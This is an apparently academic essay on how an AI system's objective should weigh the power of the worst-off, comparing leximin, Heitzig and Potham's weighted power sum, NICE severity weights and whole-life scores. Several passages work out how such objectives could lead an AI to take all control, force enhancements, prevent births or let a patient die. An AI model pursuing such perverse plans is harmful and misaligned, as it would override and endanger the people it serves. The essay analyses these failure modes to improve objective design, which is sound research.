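Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" because his cases can easily be extended to large numbers of people. For example, a country has to decide whether its doctors should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and this choice may affect several hundred thousand people. He also asked how many people have to be involved before a different morality applies.

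Gibson (2021) offers a version of Rawls's reply that doesn't depend on the number of people. He is responding to the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who applies maximin and leximin to individual patients. For Gibson, the difference principle governs how major institutions distribute rights, duties and the advantages of cooperation. It expresses reciprocity, meaning that the better endowed may benefit from cooperation on terms that everyone else can accept. In his view, a hospital can't use it to decide which patient to treat.

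This is a fair defence of Rawls, but it is little use to someone designing an AI objective. A system that ranks its possible actions by leximin applies the rule in the way Rawls ruled out, so the designer can't rely on his arguments for the rule. A system that decided how a whole city's services work would be closer to what he had in mind.

The appeal to reciprocity also makes it unclear whether the principle covers Ben. Rawls assumed that citizens cooperate over a complete life. Wong notes in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice* that Rawls very much doubted whether his theory could settle what society owes to people who can't cooperate in this way.

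### Counting a group as the worst-off

One way to keep Rawls's priority without the tiny-gain problem is to apply it to a broad group. Rawls suggested defining this group as, for example, everyone with less than half the median income and wealth, or everyone with less than the average unskilled worker. Within the group, large gains to some could outweigh small losses to others. He admitted that any such line would be partly arbitrary.

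How the worst-off group is defined matters a great deal. Suppose it is everyone with a below-average power score, and three people have 1, 9 and 9 bits under one option and 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 under another. Under both options, only the first person is below average. Since the group has absolute priority, the second option has to rank higher, although it gives the first person only half a bit more and leaves each of the others with 6.5 bits fewer.

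Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that this problem affects every definition that excludes the best-off people from the group whenever there is some inequality. As far as they know, that includes all the relative definitions in practical use. If the worst-off person belongs to the group and the ranking has no cycles, no option can rank above another that is better for the worst-off person. So a rule meant to balance gains and losses within the group ends up very close to leximin.

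The paper's own rule avoids this problem by setting its cut-off a fixed distance above the lowest score. But the rule adds up the scores below the cut-off, so the system will usually help whoever in that group gains most from its effort, and Ben may wait a long time for help.

### The bottomless pit

Philosophers sometimes call a claim "bottomless" when meeting it could use up all of a society's resources. Wong discusses this problem in connection with her own proposal, which requires society to first give everyone the conditions they need to develop the capacities for understanding and exercising basic rights. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities may never develop these capacities, however much society spends.

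Absolute priority can create such a claim even for someone whose needs are modest. Suppose the first million dollars spent on Ben raises his score by half a bit, and each further million adds half as much as the one before. The tenth million adds about 0.001 bits. Under leximin, spending it is as justified as spending the first, and so is spending the eleventh. Spending stops only when the money runs out, when spending more would push someone else below Ben, or when the gain is exactly zero. This problem did not arise in the earlier example of the therapist's time because Ben reached a firm limit after four hours.

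Wong points out that the objection assumes that success is unlikely and that whatever one person receives is lost to others. Both assumptions may hold for organ transplants and some critical care, but neither has to hold in education. A school building with clearly marked pathways, designed with disabled pupils in mind, is also less confusing for everyone else. Raising an ordinary infant is expensive for the parents but usually succeeds.

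Wong therefore wants evidence about who is likely to benefit, and from what. Some evidence exists for $550 switches that let people with profound disabilities turn on music. Software that learned to read one patient's faint signals might also help thousands of others at little extra cost.

Wong accepts that the problem remains where both assumptions hold. She answers that justice comes before efficiency, so a just society may turn out to be "shockingly expensive". That is a reasonable answer to people who would only be less rich, but it is harder to give to Cora, who has 1 bit and would lose half of it.

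Another way to limit the claim is to compare the size of the gain with the burden on other people. Sakamoto (2025) notes in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* that people don't generally regard a disability accommodation as reasonable if it imposes an excessive burden on others for a small gain. Kamm makes a similar point in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis and Fairness* with a case in which doctors can either treat a blind person's arthritis or prevent a sighted person from becoming nearly blind. Kamm thinks it acceptable to save the other person's sight, even though the blind person will be worse off without treatment. On this view, giving priority to the worse-off doesn't mean helping them regardless of how much they benefit.

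### Priority without adding up

A designer who gives up absolute priority could instead add up gains and losses, giving more weight to those of the worse-off. Many philosophers find this troubling too. In a case from T. M. Scanlon that Sakamoto quotes, a man called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue Jones at once, whether a million or a hundred million people are watching. But if losses are added up, even with extra weight on Jones's, the disappointment of enough viewers will outweigh his pain.

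A designer might want to rule this out and still accept a tiny loss to one person when everyone else gains enough, but no ranking can do both without giving up something else. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show that ruling this out leads to maximin if the ranking must also stay the same when each person is replaced by several copies.

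Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the conflict with 500 people. A hundred of them have 0 units of some benefit and four hundred have 200.

1. Give one of the hundred 3 units, at a cost of 1 unit to each of the four hundred. If small losses to many well-off people can't outweigh this gain, it is an improvement.
2. Do the same for each of the others in turn. After a hundred improvements, the hundred have 3 units each and the four hundred have 100.
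3. Now take just five people. If a small loss to one person is acceptable when everyone else gains enough, it is better for one to have 0 and four to have 200 than for one to have 3 and four to have 100.
4. Make a hundred copies of those five people. The starting point is now better than the end point, although every step between them was an improvement.

The numbers are illustrative, but the proof also works for other numbers. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the result, each of which gives up something. Three of them can be tried on the four-person example.

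#### Doubling the weights

The geometric Gini rule weights the best-off person's score by 1, the next person's by 2, then 4, 8 and so on. Helping Cora scores 10, doing nothing 6, the programme for Ben 3.004 and taking all control 0. This order is sensible, but it depends on population size. With eleven people in each of the four positions, the rule still ranks helping the Coras first, but with twelve it ranks the programme first, even though each Ben still gains only 0.001 bits. The more people between Ben and Dev, the more often the weights double, so in a city the rule would behave much like leximin. Fleurbaey and colleagues suggest that inequality may be more alarming in a large population, but they still find the dependence on population size hard to accept.

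Sakamoto has examined which rules are compatible with Scanlon's idea. One rule accepts a small loss to one person when at least a fixed number of others, such as a million, gain enough. No consistent ranking that prefers whatever is better for everybody can combine this rule with even a minimal version of Scanlon's idea. A rule that requires a fixed share of the population to gain enough, such as 90%, can be combined with it. But the same loss to one person would then require 9,000 beneficiaries in a town of 10,000 and 900,000 in a city of a million.

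#### A poverty line

Another rule first minimises how far people fall short of a fixed line, giving extra weight to those furthest below it, and considers power above the line only to break ties. With the line at 1 bit and scores weighted by their square roots, helping Cora comes first and the programme for Ben third. But the programme would come first if it left Cora and Dev with exactly 1 bit each. Cora would then have 2 bits less than if she were helped, and Dev 3 bits less, in exchange for Ben's gain of 0.001 bits. The jump at zero remains for power above the line, though pushing anyone below the line counts against an option. This may be acceptable if the line marks a decent amount of power, but much less so if the designer sets it low.

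#### The largest complaint

Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon proposed comparing people's complaints one at a time. In the version that works best, a person's complaint about an option is the gap between their weighted score under that option and the highest weighted score they could have had under any available option. The system picks the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

Suppose scores are again weighted by their square roots. Ben's complaint is 0.03 if the system helps Cora, while Cora's is 1.02 if it chooses the programme, so it helps Cora. Ana has no complaint because nothing would do more for her. Ben's complaint shrinks smoothly to zero as his possible gain does, so there is no jump at zero.

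The drawback is that options nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose one option gives Cora 4 bits and Dev 5, while another gives Cora 1 and Dev 9. If these are the only options, the model picks the first. Now add a third option, which gives Cora nothing and Dev 16. Dev's complaint about the first option rises from 0.76 to 1.76, because he could now have 16 bits. The largest complaint about the second option is still 1, so the model switches to it. An AI system that generates its own options could therefore reverse its decision about Cora just by adding a plan that gives Dev far more power. Fleurbaey and colleagues are divided on how bad this is. Two think a rule for permissible choices has to avoid such reversals, and the third doesn't.

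### What people think

Public opinion might help decide how much priority the worst-off should have. Sakamoto cites four experimental studies, published between 2015 and 2023, as support for balancing the interests of majorities and minorities. The studies are some evidence against both leximin and a plain total, but they don't give a designer an exchange rate between Ben's bits and Cora's.

Asking people about their own lives doesn't give such a rate either. Kamm criticises the philosopher Peter Singer for reasoning this way about health. Suppose people would give up six months of a ten-year life to avoid a permanently damaged ankle. On Singer's approach, curing twenty-one damaged ankles would then be better than saving someone's life for ten years. Kamm objects that someone who makes this trade in their own life gets the benefit as well as the loss, whereas here one person dies so that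 twenty-one others can walk more comfortably. Similarly, a designer who knows what Dev would give up to go from 4 bits to 5 still doesn't know how much of Ben's power the system may take to get Dev there.

A useful survey would ask about gains and losses to different people, including gains as small as Ben's. It would have to describe them in terms of outcomes, because few people have any intuition about a thousandth of a bit.

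### What a capable AI system might do

Harsanyi conceded that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism have similar practical results in most everyday situations. Rawls warned against making too much of counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and the important question is how often and how badly. An AI system that searches through very many plans will find unusual cases more often than a legislature would. If a plan exists that adds 0.001 bits to the worst-off person's power and ruins everyone else, a good optimiser is likely to find it.

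A more capable AI system may also behave worse under the same objective. When nothing can be done for people at the floor, leximin gives priority to the next-worst-off person. As technology improves, treatments will be able to slightly raise the scores of more people at the floor, and each of them will then have absolute priority over everyone who is better off.

Some of the strange interventions that people worry about follow from absolute priority itself, while others need further assumptions.

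| Intervention | Does absolute priority suffice? | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing everyone else to almost nothing for a tiny gain at the bottom | Yes | The option exists and the system finds it |
| Directing all research at people near the floor | Nearly | The score counts small chances of success as gains |
| Directing all research at one condition | No | That condition alone accounts for the lowest scores that can be raised, or the budget can't be divided |
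| Prolonging dying at ruinous cost | No | Death counts as the floor, and the patient still has some measurable power |
| Enhancing people without their consent | No | The objective ignores how gains come about, and force works better than an offer |

The third row may be surprising. Suppose ten people are at 0 because of ten different conditions. Spending the whole research budget on one condition leaves nine people at 0, whereas dividing it gives all ten a small chance of improvement. If those chances count as gains, leximin ranks dividing the budget higher. Cora's and Dev's illnesses would still get no funding unless they threatened to bring Cora or Dev down to 0.

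How the objective treats dying patients depends on how the designer scores death. If a dead person counts as having 0 bits, a patient who can still answer yes/no questions with 70% accuracy has 0.12 bits to lose, and the system will keep that patient alive at almost any loss of power to people who have more. It has no such reason to prolong the life of someone who is permanently unconscious and already scores 0. Removing dead people from the calculation is a much more dangerous mistake, because the lowest score then rises when the person with that score dies, so the objective rewards letting that person die.

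Forced enhancement can arise without any priority for the worst-off. Fleurbaey and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that only the resulting distribution of benefits matters. They point out that this assumption makes no distinction between forcing someone to go jogging and persuading them to, and they would reject it for that reason. A system that maximised total power could also implant a device in someone who had refused it, if the gain were large enough. A system that gave the worst-off absolute priority would do so for a gain of 0.001 bits and make Cora bear the loss.

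## Giving the worst-off extra weight instead of absolute priority

A weighted sum rule gives Ben's gains more weight than Cora's, but only by a limited factor. Heitzig and Potham's objective uses such a rule, and it handles the four-person example well. It ranks helping Cora first and the costly programme for Ben below doing nothing. People whose scores never change don't affect the ranking, but they can make the AI system almost indifferent between the options when it acts on that ranking.

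### The formula

If person i has score sᵢ, Heitzig and Potham define the group's aggregate power as

P = −log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−ξ sᵢ),

where ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much priority the less powerful get. The formula is easiest to read at ξ = 1, the value in their 2025 version. Since 2 to the power of someone's score is the number of outcomes they can reliably bring about, each person then adds one divided by that number. Dev, with sixteen outcomes, adds 1/16, and Ana, with one, adds 1. Because of the minus sign, a smaller sum is better.

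| Option | Ana | Ben | Cora | Dev | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 2.5625 |
| 2. Help Cora | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 2.1875 |
| 3. Run a very costly programme for Ben | 1 | 0.9993 | 0.7071 | 0.25 | 2.9564 |
| 4. The AI takes all control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The order of the outcomes is 2, 1, 3, 4. Ana adds 1 to every sum, so neither she nor a million people like her could change that order.

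The jump at zero is also gone. At ξ = 1, a tiny gain counts twice as much for someone who has one bit less. When the system does nothing, a tiny gain for Ben therefore counts twice as much as the same gain for Cora and sixteen times as much as for Dev. A loss of about 0.002 bits to Cora would cancel out Ben's gain of 0.001 bits, and the programme reduces her power by half a bit.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) roughly quantify the trade-off for people with many options. Taking one option from someone must be offset by giving at least two to another person with the same number, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

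### Where the formula comes from

The 2026 version derives the rule from conditions that a ranking should satisfy. The first important condition is independence, which is separability applied to power scores. Together with some standard conditions, independence implies that the rule must transform each person's score and add up the results.

The next condition, delay invariance, requires the ranking to stay the same if every goal becomes harder to attain by the same factor, which lowers everyone's score by the same number of bits. Only three kinds of rule then remain: those that add up 2^(ξs), the scores s themselves, or −2^(−ξs).

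Inequality aversion, the Pigou–Dalton principle, excludes both the plain total of bits and the total number of outcomes. If Dev gives Cora one bit, the total of bits doesn't change and the total number of outcomes falls. Limited trade-off requires that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for certain losses. It excludes both rules too, because under them a large enough gain makes up for any loss.

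The derivation has a gap at the lowest possible score, which is 0. Delay invariance compares situations in which all of a person's capabilities have shrunk by the same factor. In the 2026 version, though, the present state always satisfies some goal, and no delay can shrink that goal's capability of 1. Taken literally, the condition therefore never applies. The proof also assumes that scores can take any value, although they can't fall below 0. The formula is still a sensible choice, but a designer shouldn't treat it as the only one the axioms allow.

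What the formula does for people with very little power is clearest in the paper's Corollary 4.1. If

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1,

then taking one person from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by raising k other people from 1 bit each to any level whatever. The proof is short. Beforehand, these k + 1 people add 2^(−ξ) each, which comes to at most 1. Afterwards, the person who lost their last choice adds 1 alone, and the others still add something, so the sum has gone up.

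At ξ = 1, the extra weight protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person, at ξ = 2 against gains to three, and at ξ = 10 against gains to 1,023. Protecting it against gains to everyone else in a city of a million takes a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

### Why a larger ξ is not simply safer

Raising ξ also changes how the rule treats the four options.

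| ξ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5625 | 2.1875 | 2.9564 | 4 | Help Cora |
| 5 | 2.0313 | 2.0000 | 2.1743 | 4 | Help Cora |
| 10 | 2.0010 | 2.0000 | 2.0243 | 4 | Help Cora |
| 15 | 2.0000 | 2.0000 | 1.9952 | 4 | Programme for Ben |

This is the exponential sum that approximates leximin, written with powers of 2, so the programme for Ben comes first once ξ is above about 13.5. By then the sum is little more than a count of the people at the floor. Helping Cora lowers it by 0.375 at ξ = 1 but by only 0.001 at ξ = 10. As ξ rises, P divided by ξ approaches the lowest score in the group, so the flatness of maximin returns.

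This makes ξ hard to choose. A ξ of 20 would keep gains to the rest of the city from outweighing the loss of Cora's last bit, but raising her from 1 bit to 3 would then lower the sum by only about a millionth.

### How people at the floor dilute the system's choices

Heitzig and Potham don't want the system always to take the top-ranked option. Some actions will look empowering only because the world model is wrong or because the score misses some aspect of power, and a system that maximises fully would seek those out. They have it choose at random instead, with better options more likely:

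probability of action a ∝ (E[2^(−L)])^(−β).

Here E stands for the average over what may happen after action a, and β is the choice sharpness. At β = 0 the system picks blindly, and a very large β makes it a full maximiser. L is long-term power, which combines the values of P at successive times:

L = −log₂ E[(Σᵤ γ^u 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ].

Pᵤ is the aggregate power u steps ahead, and γ, just below 1, gives later steps less weight. η (eta) represents aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) represents aversion to uncertainty.

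Suppose the system considers only the next state, and η and ρ are both 1. Everything except the sums then drops out, and the odds of choosing option a over option b are

(sum under b / sum under a)^β.

These odds depend on the ratio of the sums, which changes when the same number is added to both. With only Cora and Dev, the sum is 0.5625 for doing nothing and 0.1875 for helping Cora. The first is three times the second, so a sharpness of 5 gives odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favour of helping. Adding Ana and Ben raises both sums by 2, to 2.5625 and 2.1875, and the odds fall to about 2.2 to 1.

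| People in the sum | Odds of helping Cora over doing nothing | Chance that the AI takes all control |
|---|---|---|
| Cora and Dev | 243 to 1 | 1 in 139,000 |
| Cora, Dev, Ana and Ben | 2.2 to 1 | 2.8% |
| The same four and 100 more people at the floor | 1.02 to 1 | 24% |

The last column assumes that all four options are available. In the bottom row, the system chooses almost at random, so it takes control nearly one time in four. The ranking is 2, 1, 3, 4 in every row.

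Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this effect, and their experiment could not have revealed it because the sum included only one person. They used a sharpness of 5 in a small grid world, with that simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way.

Any large population dilutes the effect of the system's choices, but people at the floor dilute it far more than others. At ξ = 1, one person at the floor adds as much to the sum as 1,024 people with 10 bits each. By earlier estimates, roughly 17,000 people in a city of a million are at the floor at any moment, most of them infants. If everyone else has 10 bits, those 17,000 account for about 95% of the sum.

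The system is still very unlikely to take control away from everybody in the city. Doing so would multiply the sum by more than 50, and the odds against it are hundreds of millions to one. But a single resident has almost no protection. If the system can either take away her last reliable choice or leave it alone, the odds of leaving it alone are about 1.0001 to 1. Corollary 4.1 still holds, since it concerns the ranking, but it does little for her because the ranking barely affects which option the system chooses.

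### Sharper choices and other repairs

The obvious remedy is to increase the sharpness as the population grows. Raising it in proportion, from 5 for 4 people to 130 for 104 people, would give odds of 1.6 to 1 for helping Cora. This stops most of the decline but doesn't reverse it. Restoring the odds to 2.2 to 1 takes a sharpness of about 216, and restoring them to 243 to 1 takes about 1,500.

A high sharpness brings back the danger that the random choice was meant to limit, which is that the system acts on a mistaken estimate. Suppose it wrongly estimates that doing nothing would raise each of the 102 people at the floor by 0.01 bits, perhaps because it predicts a quieter ward and its score rewards predictability. Together, these mistaken gains lower the sum by 0.70, almost twice as much as helping Cora does. At a sharpness of 5, the odds between helping Cora and doing nothing are still nearly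 even, but at 1,500 they are 127 to 1 in favor of doing nothing.

The designer could also base the odds on the difference between the sums. People whose scores don't change would then have no effect on the odds, however many there are. But Heitzig and Potham used ratios because the odds then stay the same when all the sums grow by the same factor, as they do if some new uncertainty makes every goal 10% less likely to be attained. With differences, that uncertainty would raise odds of 243 to 1 to about 880 to 1, although nothing about the choice itself had changed.

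Heitzig and Potham also suggest giving a system some other task and permitting only actions that don't reduce aggregate power in the long run. If doing nothing keeps power at its present level, helping Cora passes this test, while the programme for Ben and taking all control fail. With η = 1, adding any number of people at the floor doesn't change these results. However, this limit gives the system no reason to help Cora, and there may be situations where every available action reduces aggregate power.

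For an objective that covers a whole population, such a limit looks safer than very high sharpness because it rules out taking control outright. The system could then use moderate sharpness to choose among the permitted actions.

### Uneven power over time

When η is greater than 1, people at the floor can also change the ranking. Each time step then adds the sum raised to the power η, so good periods cannot fully make up for bad ones. Heitzig and Potham want this because it stops the system from trading a person's present power too freely against later power.

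Suppose η = 2, there is no discounting, and Cora is the only person. She can have a reliable choice among four outcomes today and four tomorrow, or among three today and eight tomorrow. The steady plan scores 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125 and the uneven one scores (1/3)² + (1/8)² ≈ 0.127. Lower scores are better, so the system chooses the steady plan.

If we add Ana, who contributes 1 on each day under both plans, the steady plan scores 2 × (5/4)² = 3.125 and the uneven one scores (4/3)² + (9/8)² = 3.043. The system switches to the uneven plan, although nothing has changed for Cora and neither plan helps Ana.

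As the sum grows, any change in Cora's power becomes smaller by comparison, so unevenness in her power matters less. If people at the floor make the sum ten times larger, the aversion to unevenness is about a tenth as strong. When ρ is 2, the same happens with risk, because the figures stay the same if the two days become two equally likely results of a gamble. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which combines each person's power over time before combining people, would avoid the problem because Ana would again add one fixed amount.

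### Births, deaths and scores below zero

Every person adds a positive amount to the sum, so a larger population always scores worse. A newborn at the floor adds 1, more than twice what helping Cora subtracts. A system that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to prevent births, including those of people who would grow up to have ordinary power.

The same applies at the end of life. If people drop out of the sum when they die, Ana's death improves it by 1. The designer can prevent this by still counting a dead person as 0 bits, but then a city of a million would add about 7,700 such terms a year, each diluting the system's choices further. It is probably better to compare options over a fixed list of people and treat decisions about births separately. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but these problems already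 arise with four people.

Scores below zero cause another distortion. The care-home resident with the daily lottery has a 2025 score of −3 bits, which adds 8 to the sum at ξ = 1. Switching to daily bingo reduces the sum by 7. Raising Cora from 1 bit to unlimited power reduces it by at most 0.5, so bingo for one resident counts for more than unlimited power for fourteen people like Cora. A designer who uses this rule should pair it with a score that can't go below zero.

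### A public rule with limited weights

Health services have had to choose such weights. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments England's National Health Service has to fund. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Its manual, NICE (2022), last updated in March 2026, gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions.

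Severity means the future health that patients lose under current treatment, compared with other people of the same age and sex. NICE measures this shortfall both in QALYs and as a proportion, and uses whichever gives the higher weight.

| Weight | Proportion of future health lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

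*A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of a condition that halves people's quality of life from age 20 and shortens their lives from 80 years to 70. At 20, they can expect 25 more QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35, or 58%. Wailoo leaves out discounting for simplicity, but NICE discounts future health by 3.5% a year, which reduces the loss to about 13 or 14 QALYs and the weight from 1.7 to 1.2.

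The severity weights replaced a 2009 rule that gave extra weight to treatments that extended the lives of patients with very little time left. A dying patient can still qualify for the top weight by losing 95% of a short remaining life expectancy, and a child with a lifelong condition can qualify by losing 18 QALYs. Patients' past health doesn't affect the weight.

The weights limit how much spending a small gain can justify. NICE normally looks for a cost of at most £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY and requires an increasingly strong case above that. At the top weight, a gain of 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours in full health, would justify spending around £60. Leximin would put no limit on the cost if the patient were the worst-off person.

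For very rare diseases, NICE uses a different scheme, with a threshold of £100,000 per QALY and weights that rise from 1 to 3 with the size of the benefit. A patient has to gain more than 10 QALYs to get any extra weight, and at least 30 to get the full weight. This is almost the reverse of leximin, under which the size of a gain to the worst-off doesn't matter.

NICE gives the worst-off modest priority compared with Heitzig and Potham's rule. At ξ = 1, a tiny gain counts sixteen times as much for Ben as for Dev, whereas NICE's highest ordinary weight is 1.7 times its lowest. A designer would have to set ξ to about 0.19 to get a ratio of 1.7 between Ben and Dev, and the formula would then no longer protect anyone's last bit. The comparison shows how far the formula goes beyond what one public body has been willing to adopt, but it doesn't show that ξ = 1 is too high, because QALYs aren't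 bits.

NICE also did not derive its figures from any deep ethical principle. According to its *Board meeting* paper, the average weight since the change has been very similar to that under the old rule, so other patients lose about as much under the new one. NICE planned to investigate if the average fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row.

There is some evidence that the public would give severity more weight than NICE does. Hayes analysed answers from 990 people in *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*. They seemed to care about severity at much smaller health losses than NICE's cut-offs, and they valued gains to severely ill patients more highly than NICE does at almost every level. The value they placed on a gain stopped rising once patients had lost about 65% of their future health. That plateau fits limited extra weight better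 than absolute priority, though people might answer differently about power than about health.

The weights were still in force in September 2026, when Wailoo updated the guide. They may change, since NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) describes a larger survey that could inform them. NICE has also changed how it measures quality of life. It expected the severity weight to stay the same in most decisions but recognised that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. Changing the power score may likewise change who gets help, even if the designer keeps ξ the same.

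NICE's committees see each result with and without the extra weight, so they can tell how much health other patients give up because of the weighting. An AI system could easily report its options the same way, showing the unweighted total of bits next to the weighted sum.

### When many small gains outvote one person

Under any finite weight, small gains to enough people can outweigh the claim of someone at the floor, as with the World Cup viewers in Scanlon's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* describes how Oregon ranked treatments by health produced per dollar in the early 1990s, which put capping teeth far above removing an inflamed appendix. Appendicitis can kill, but the state could cap many hundreds of teeth for the price of one operation, and the small benefits added up. Giving appendicitis patients a top weight of 1.7 would have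 reversed the order only if capping teeth produced less than 1.7 times as much health per dollar.

Heitzig and Potham's rule can produce the same kind of result. Suppose a set of switches would give Ben his first reliable two-way choice, taking him from 0 bits to 1. At ξ = 1, the system would choose to give 0.1 bits each to about 7,650 people who already have 10 bits over giving Ben the switches. A software update could easily bring a gain that size to that many people in a city.

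The reply is that the designer can push this number very high without giving anyone absolute priority.

| ξ | People with 10 bits who outweigh Ben's first bit by gaining 0.1 bits each | People with 10 bits whose gains can't outweigh it, however large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,650 | 512 |
| 2 | 6.1 million | 786,000 |
| 3 | 5 billion | 940 million |

At ξ = 3, the small gains would have to reach more than half the world's population, and the rule still ranks helping Cora above the programme for Ben. But dilution is worse, with the odds of helping Cora over doing nothing falling from 2.2:1 to about 1.35:1 at the same sharpness.

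This reply works when the competing gains go to people who are already powerful, but much less well when they go to people with only slightly more power than Ben. Even at ξ = 3, nine people like Cora who each go from 1 bit to 2 outweigh his first bit. Someone who thinks giving one person a first choice should come before giving any number of people a second will reject the rule. But the nine also have very little power, and leaving them all where they are for Ben's sake needs a justification too.

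## Comparing whole lives, or people with their own potential

Leximin and the weighted sum rule both work on a list of people's scores at one moment. A designer can keep either rule and change what goes on the list. If the list shows each person's power over a whole life, most infants and many dying people no longer have the lowest scores, because they have ordinary power at other times. The list could instead show how far each person falls short of the best score available to them. Ana would then have no shortfall, because nothing can raise her score, and her score would no longer hide what happens to Cora and Dev.

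### Complete lives or moments

Many egalitarian philosophers compare whole lives. Thomas Nagel held that an egalitarian principle applies to the quality of people's lives from birth to death, not to what they have at a particular time. On this view, a newborn's helplessness gives it no special claim, since nearly everyone goes through it. This view also implies that an 85-year-old who spends the last week of an ordinary life unconscious has not had less than other people.

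Dennis McKerlie challenged this view in *Equality and Time* (1989). Suppose the nobles and peasants of a feudal society regularly change places. Their lives as a whole may be equally good, but many people would still object that at any moment one group lives in comfort and the other in misery. They would also object to a wretched nursing home next to expensive flats, even if the people in the flats will one day move into the home. McKerlie later defended priority for people who are badly off at a given time, whatever the rest of their lives were like. Larry Temkin, who also did not think that only complete lives mattered, added a third comparison in *Inequality* (1993), between the same stages of different lives, such as one person's old age and another's.

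There is a further practical objection to changing places when the groups exchange power. Nobles who hold all the power for ten years can cancel the exchange, while people who only have better food for ten years may not be able to. An AI system that plans to give one group control now and another group control later depends on the first group giving it up. This is a good reason to keep tracking scores at each moment, even for a designer who agrees with Nagel about justice.

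### A lifetime power score

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham give a formula for what they call individual lifetime power. If sᵢ(u) is person i's score u steps from now, then

Lᵢ = −log₂ E[(Σᵤ γᵢ^u sum term)^ρ], where the sum term is 2^(−η sᵢ(u)),

and the group's long-term power is L′ = −log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−ξ Lᵢ). The discount factor γᵢ can differ between people, and their life expectancy could inform it. The main version of the objective combines people first and then time. Heitzig and Potham prefer that order mostly for practical reasons. It gives one figure for humanity's present power, which a designer can use as a training reward or a limit, and it matches how economists usually compare generations. They note that philosophers more often combine each life first, as the appendix does.

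The formula counts only the present and the future. Every moment adds a positive amount to the sum, and a larger sum means a lower score, so even a good extra year lowers someone's score. In the table below, η and ρ are 1, there is no discounting, and an ordinary life has one year at 0 bits followed by 79 years at 5 bits. The table compares the formula with a version that covers all 80 years, past and future, counts any years after death as 0 bits, and divides the sum by 80 so that the result is in ordinary bits.

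| Person | Remaining years only, stopping at death | All 80 years, with 0 bits after death |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy newborn | −1.79 | 4.53 |
| Healthy 40-year-old | −0.32 | 4.53 |
| 79-year-old, unconscious for a final year | 0 | 4.17 |
| Baby who dies at the end of its first year | 0 | 0 |
| Newborn who will live 80 years at 0 bits | −6.32 | 0 |

In the middle column, a baby's death ranks above an ordinary life. The right-hand column gives the results a defender of complete lives would want. The healthy newborn and the dying 79-year-old are both well above the floor, while the baby who dies and the person with no power at any age stay at the floor.

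In a city of a million, a whole-life score would cut the number of people near the floor from about 17,000 to at most about 2,000. That count excludes adults who will die young, who also score badly. Someone who dies on their 25th birthday after an ordinary start scores only 0.50 bits, because the formula weights the 55 missing years heavily.

Comparing whole lives gives the system a sensible reason to prevent early deaths. For example, a baby in intensive care might be equally likely to die within the year or live an ordinary life. Its whole-life score would be 0.94 bits, and successful treatment would raise it to 4.53. Comparing present scores would show no gain from treatment, since the baby is at 0 bits today whether or not the treatment works.

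Comparing whole lives is less welcome for dying people. If Ana fell into her coma at 60 after an ordinary life, her whole-life score is about 1.8 bits, while Cora's is about 1 bit if she has had few options all her life. Ana then no longer comes before Cora. The same would be true if Ana were awake and a switch could let her choose her visitors. McKerlie's objection is strongest in that case, because Ana's good decades don't help her this week.

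Ben's whole-life score is still at the floor. Leximin applied to whole-life scores therefore still ranks the costly programme above helping Cora, because even one year with 0.001 bits raises Ben's score, which is the lowest.

With the weighted sum rule, switching to whole lives may change nothing. If ξ, η and ρ are all 1 and everyone has the same discount factor, both orders add up 2^(−s) over every person and every moment, and past years contribute only fixed amounts. Giving someone 1 bit instead of 0 for a year then counts the same for the dying 79-year-old as for a person who has never had any power. With ξ = 2 and whole lives, it counts about 19 times as much for the second person. A designer who wants people's histories to matter has to set ξ above 1 as well as change the order.

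### What a person scores after death

Any objective that covers more than a few days has to either give dead people a score or leave them out. Suppose the system does nothing for Cora, and Ana dies. The table shows how this outcome ranks under leximin and under the weighted sum at ξ = 1, where lower sums are better. For comparison, helping Cora while Ana lives gives sorted scores of 0, 0, 3 and 4 and a weighted sum of 2.1875.

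| Ana after her death | Sorted scores | Sum | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0, 1, 4 | 1.5625 | Above helping Cora, under both rules |
| Kept in at 0 bits | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 2.5625 | Same as doing nothing |
| Kept in at −1 bit | −1, 0, 1, 4 | 3.5625 | Below doing nothing, under both rules |

The first row shows how strongly leaving out the dead rewards letting someone die. Both rules prefer Ana's death to anything the system could do for Cora while Ana is alive. The system would not have to kill Ana, because it could let her die by being slow to call a doctor.

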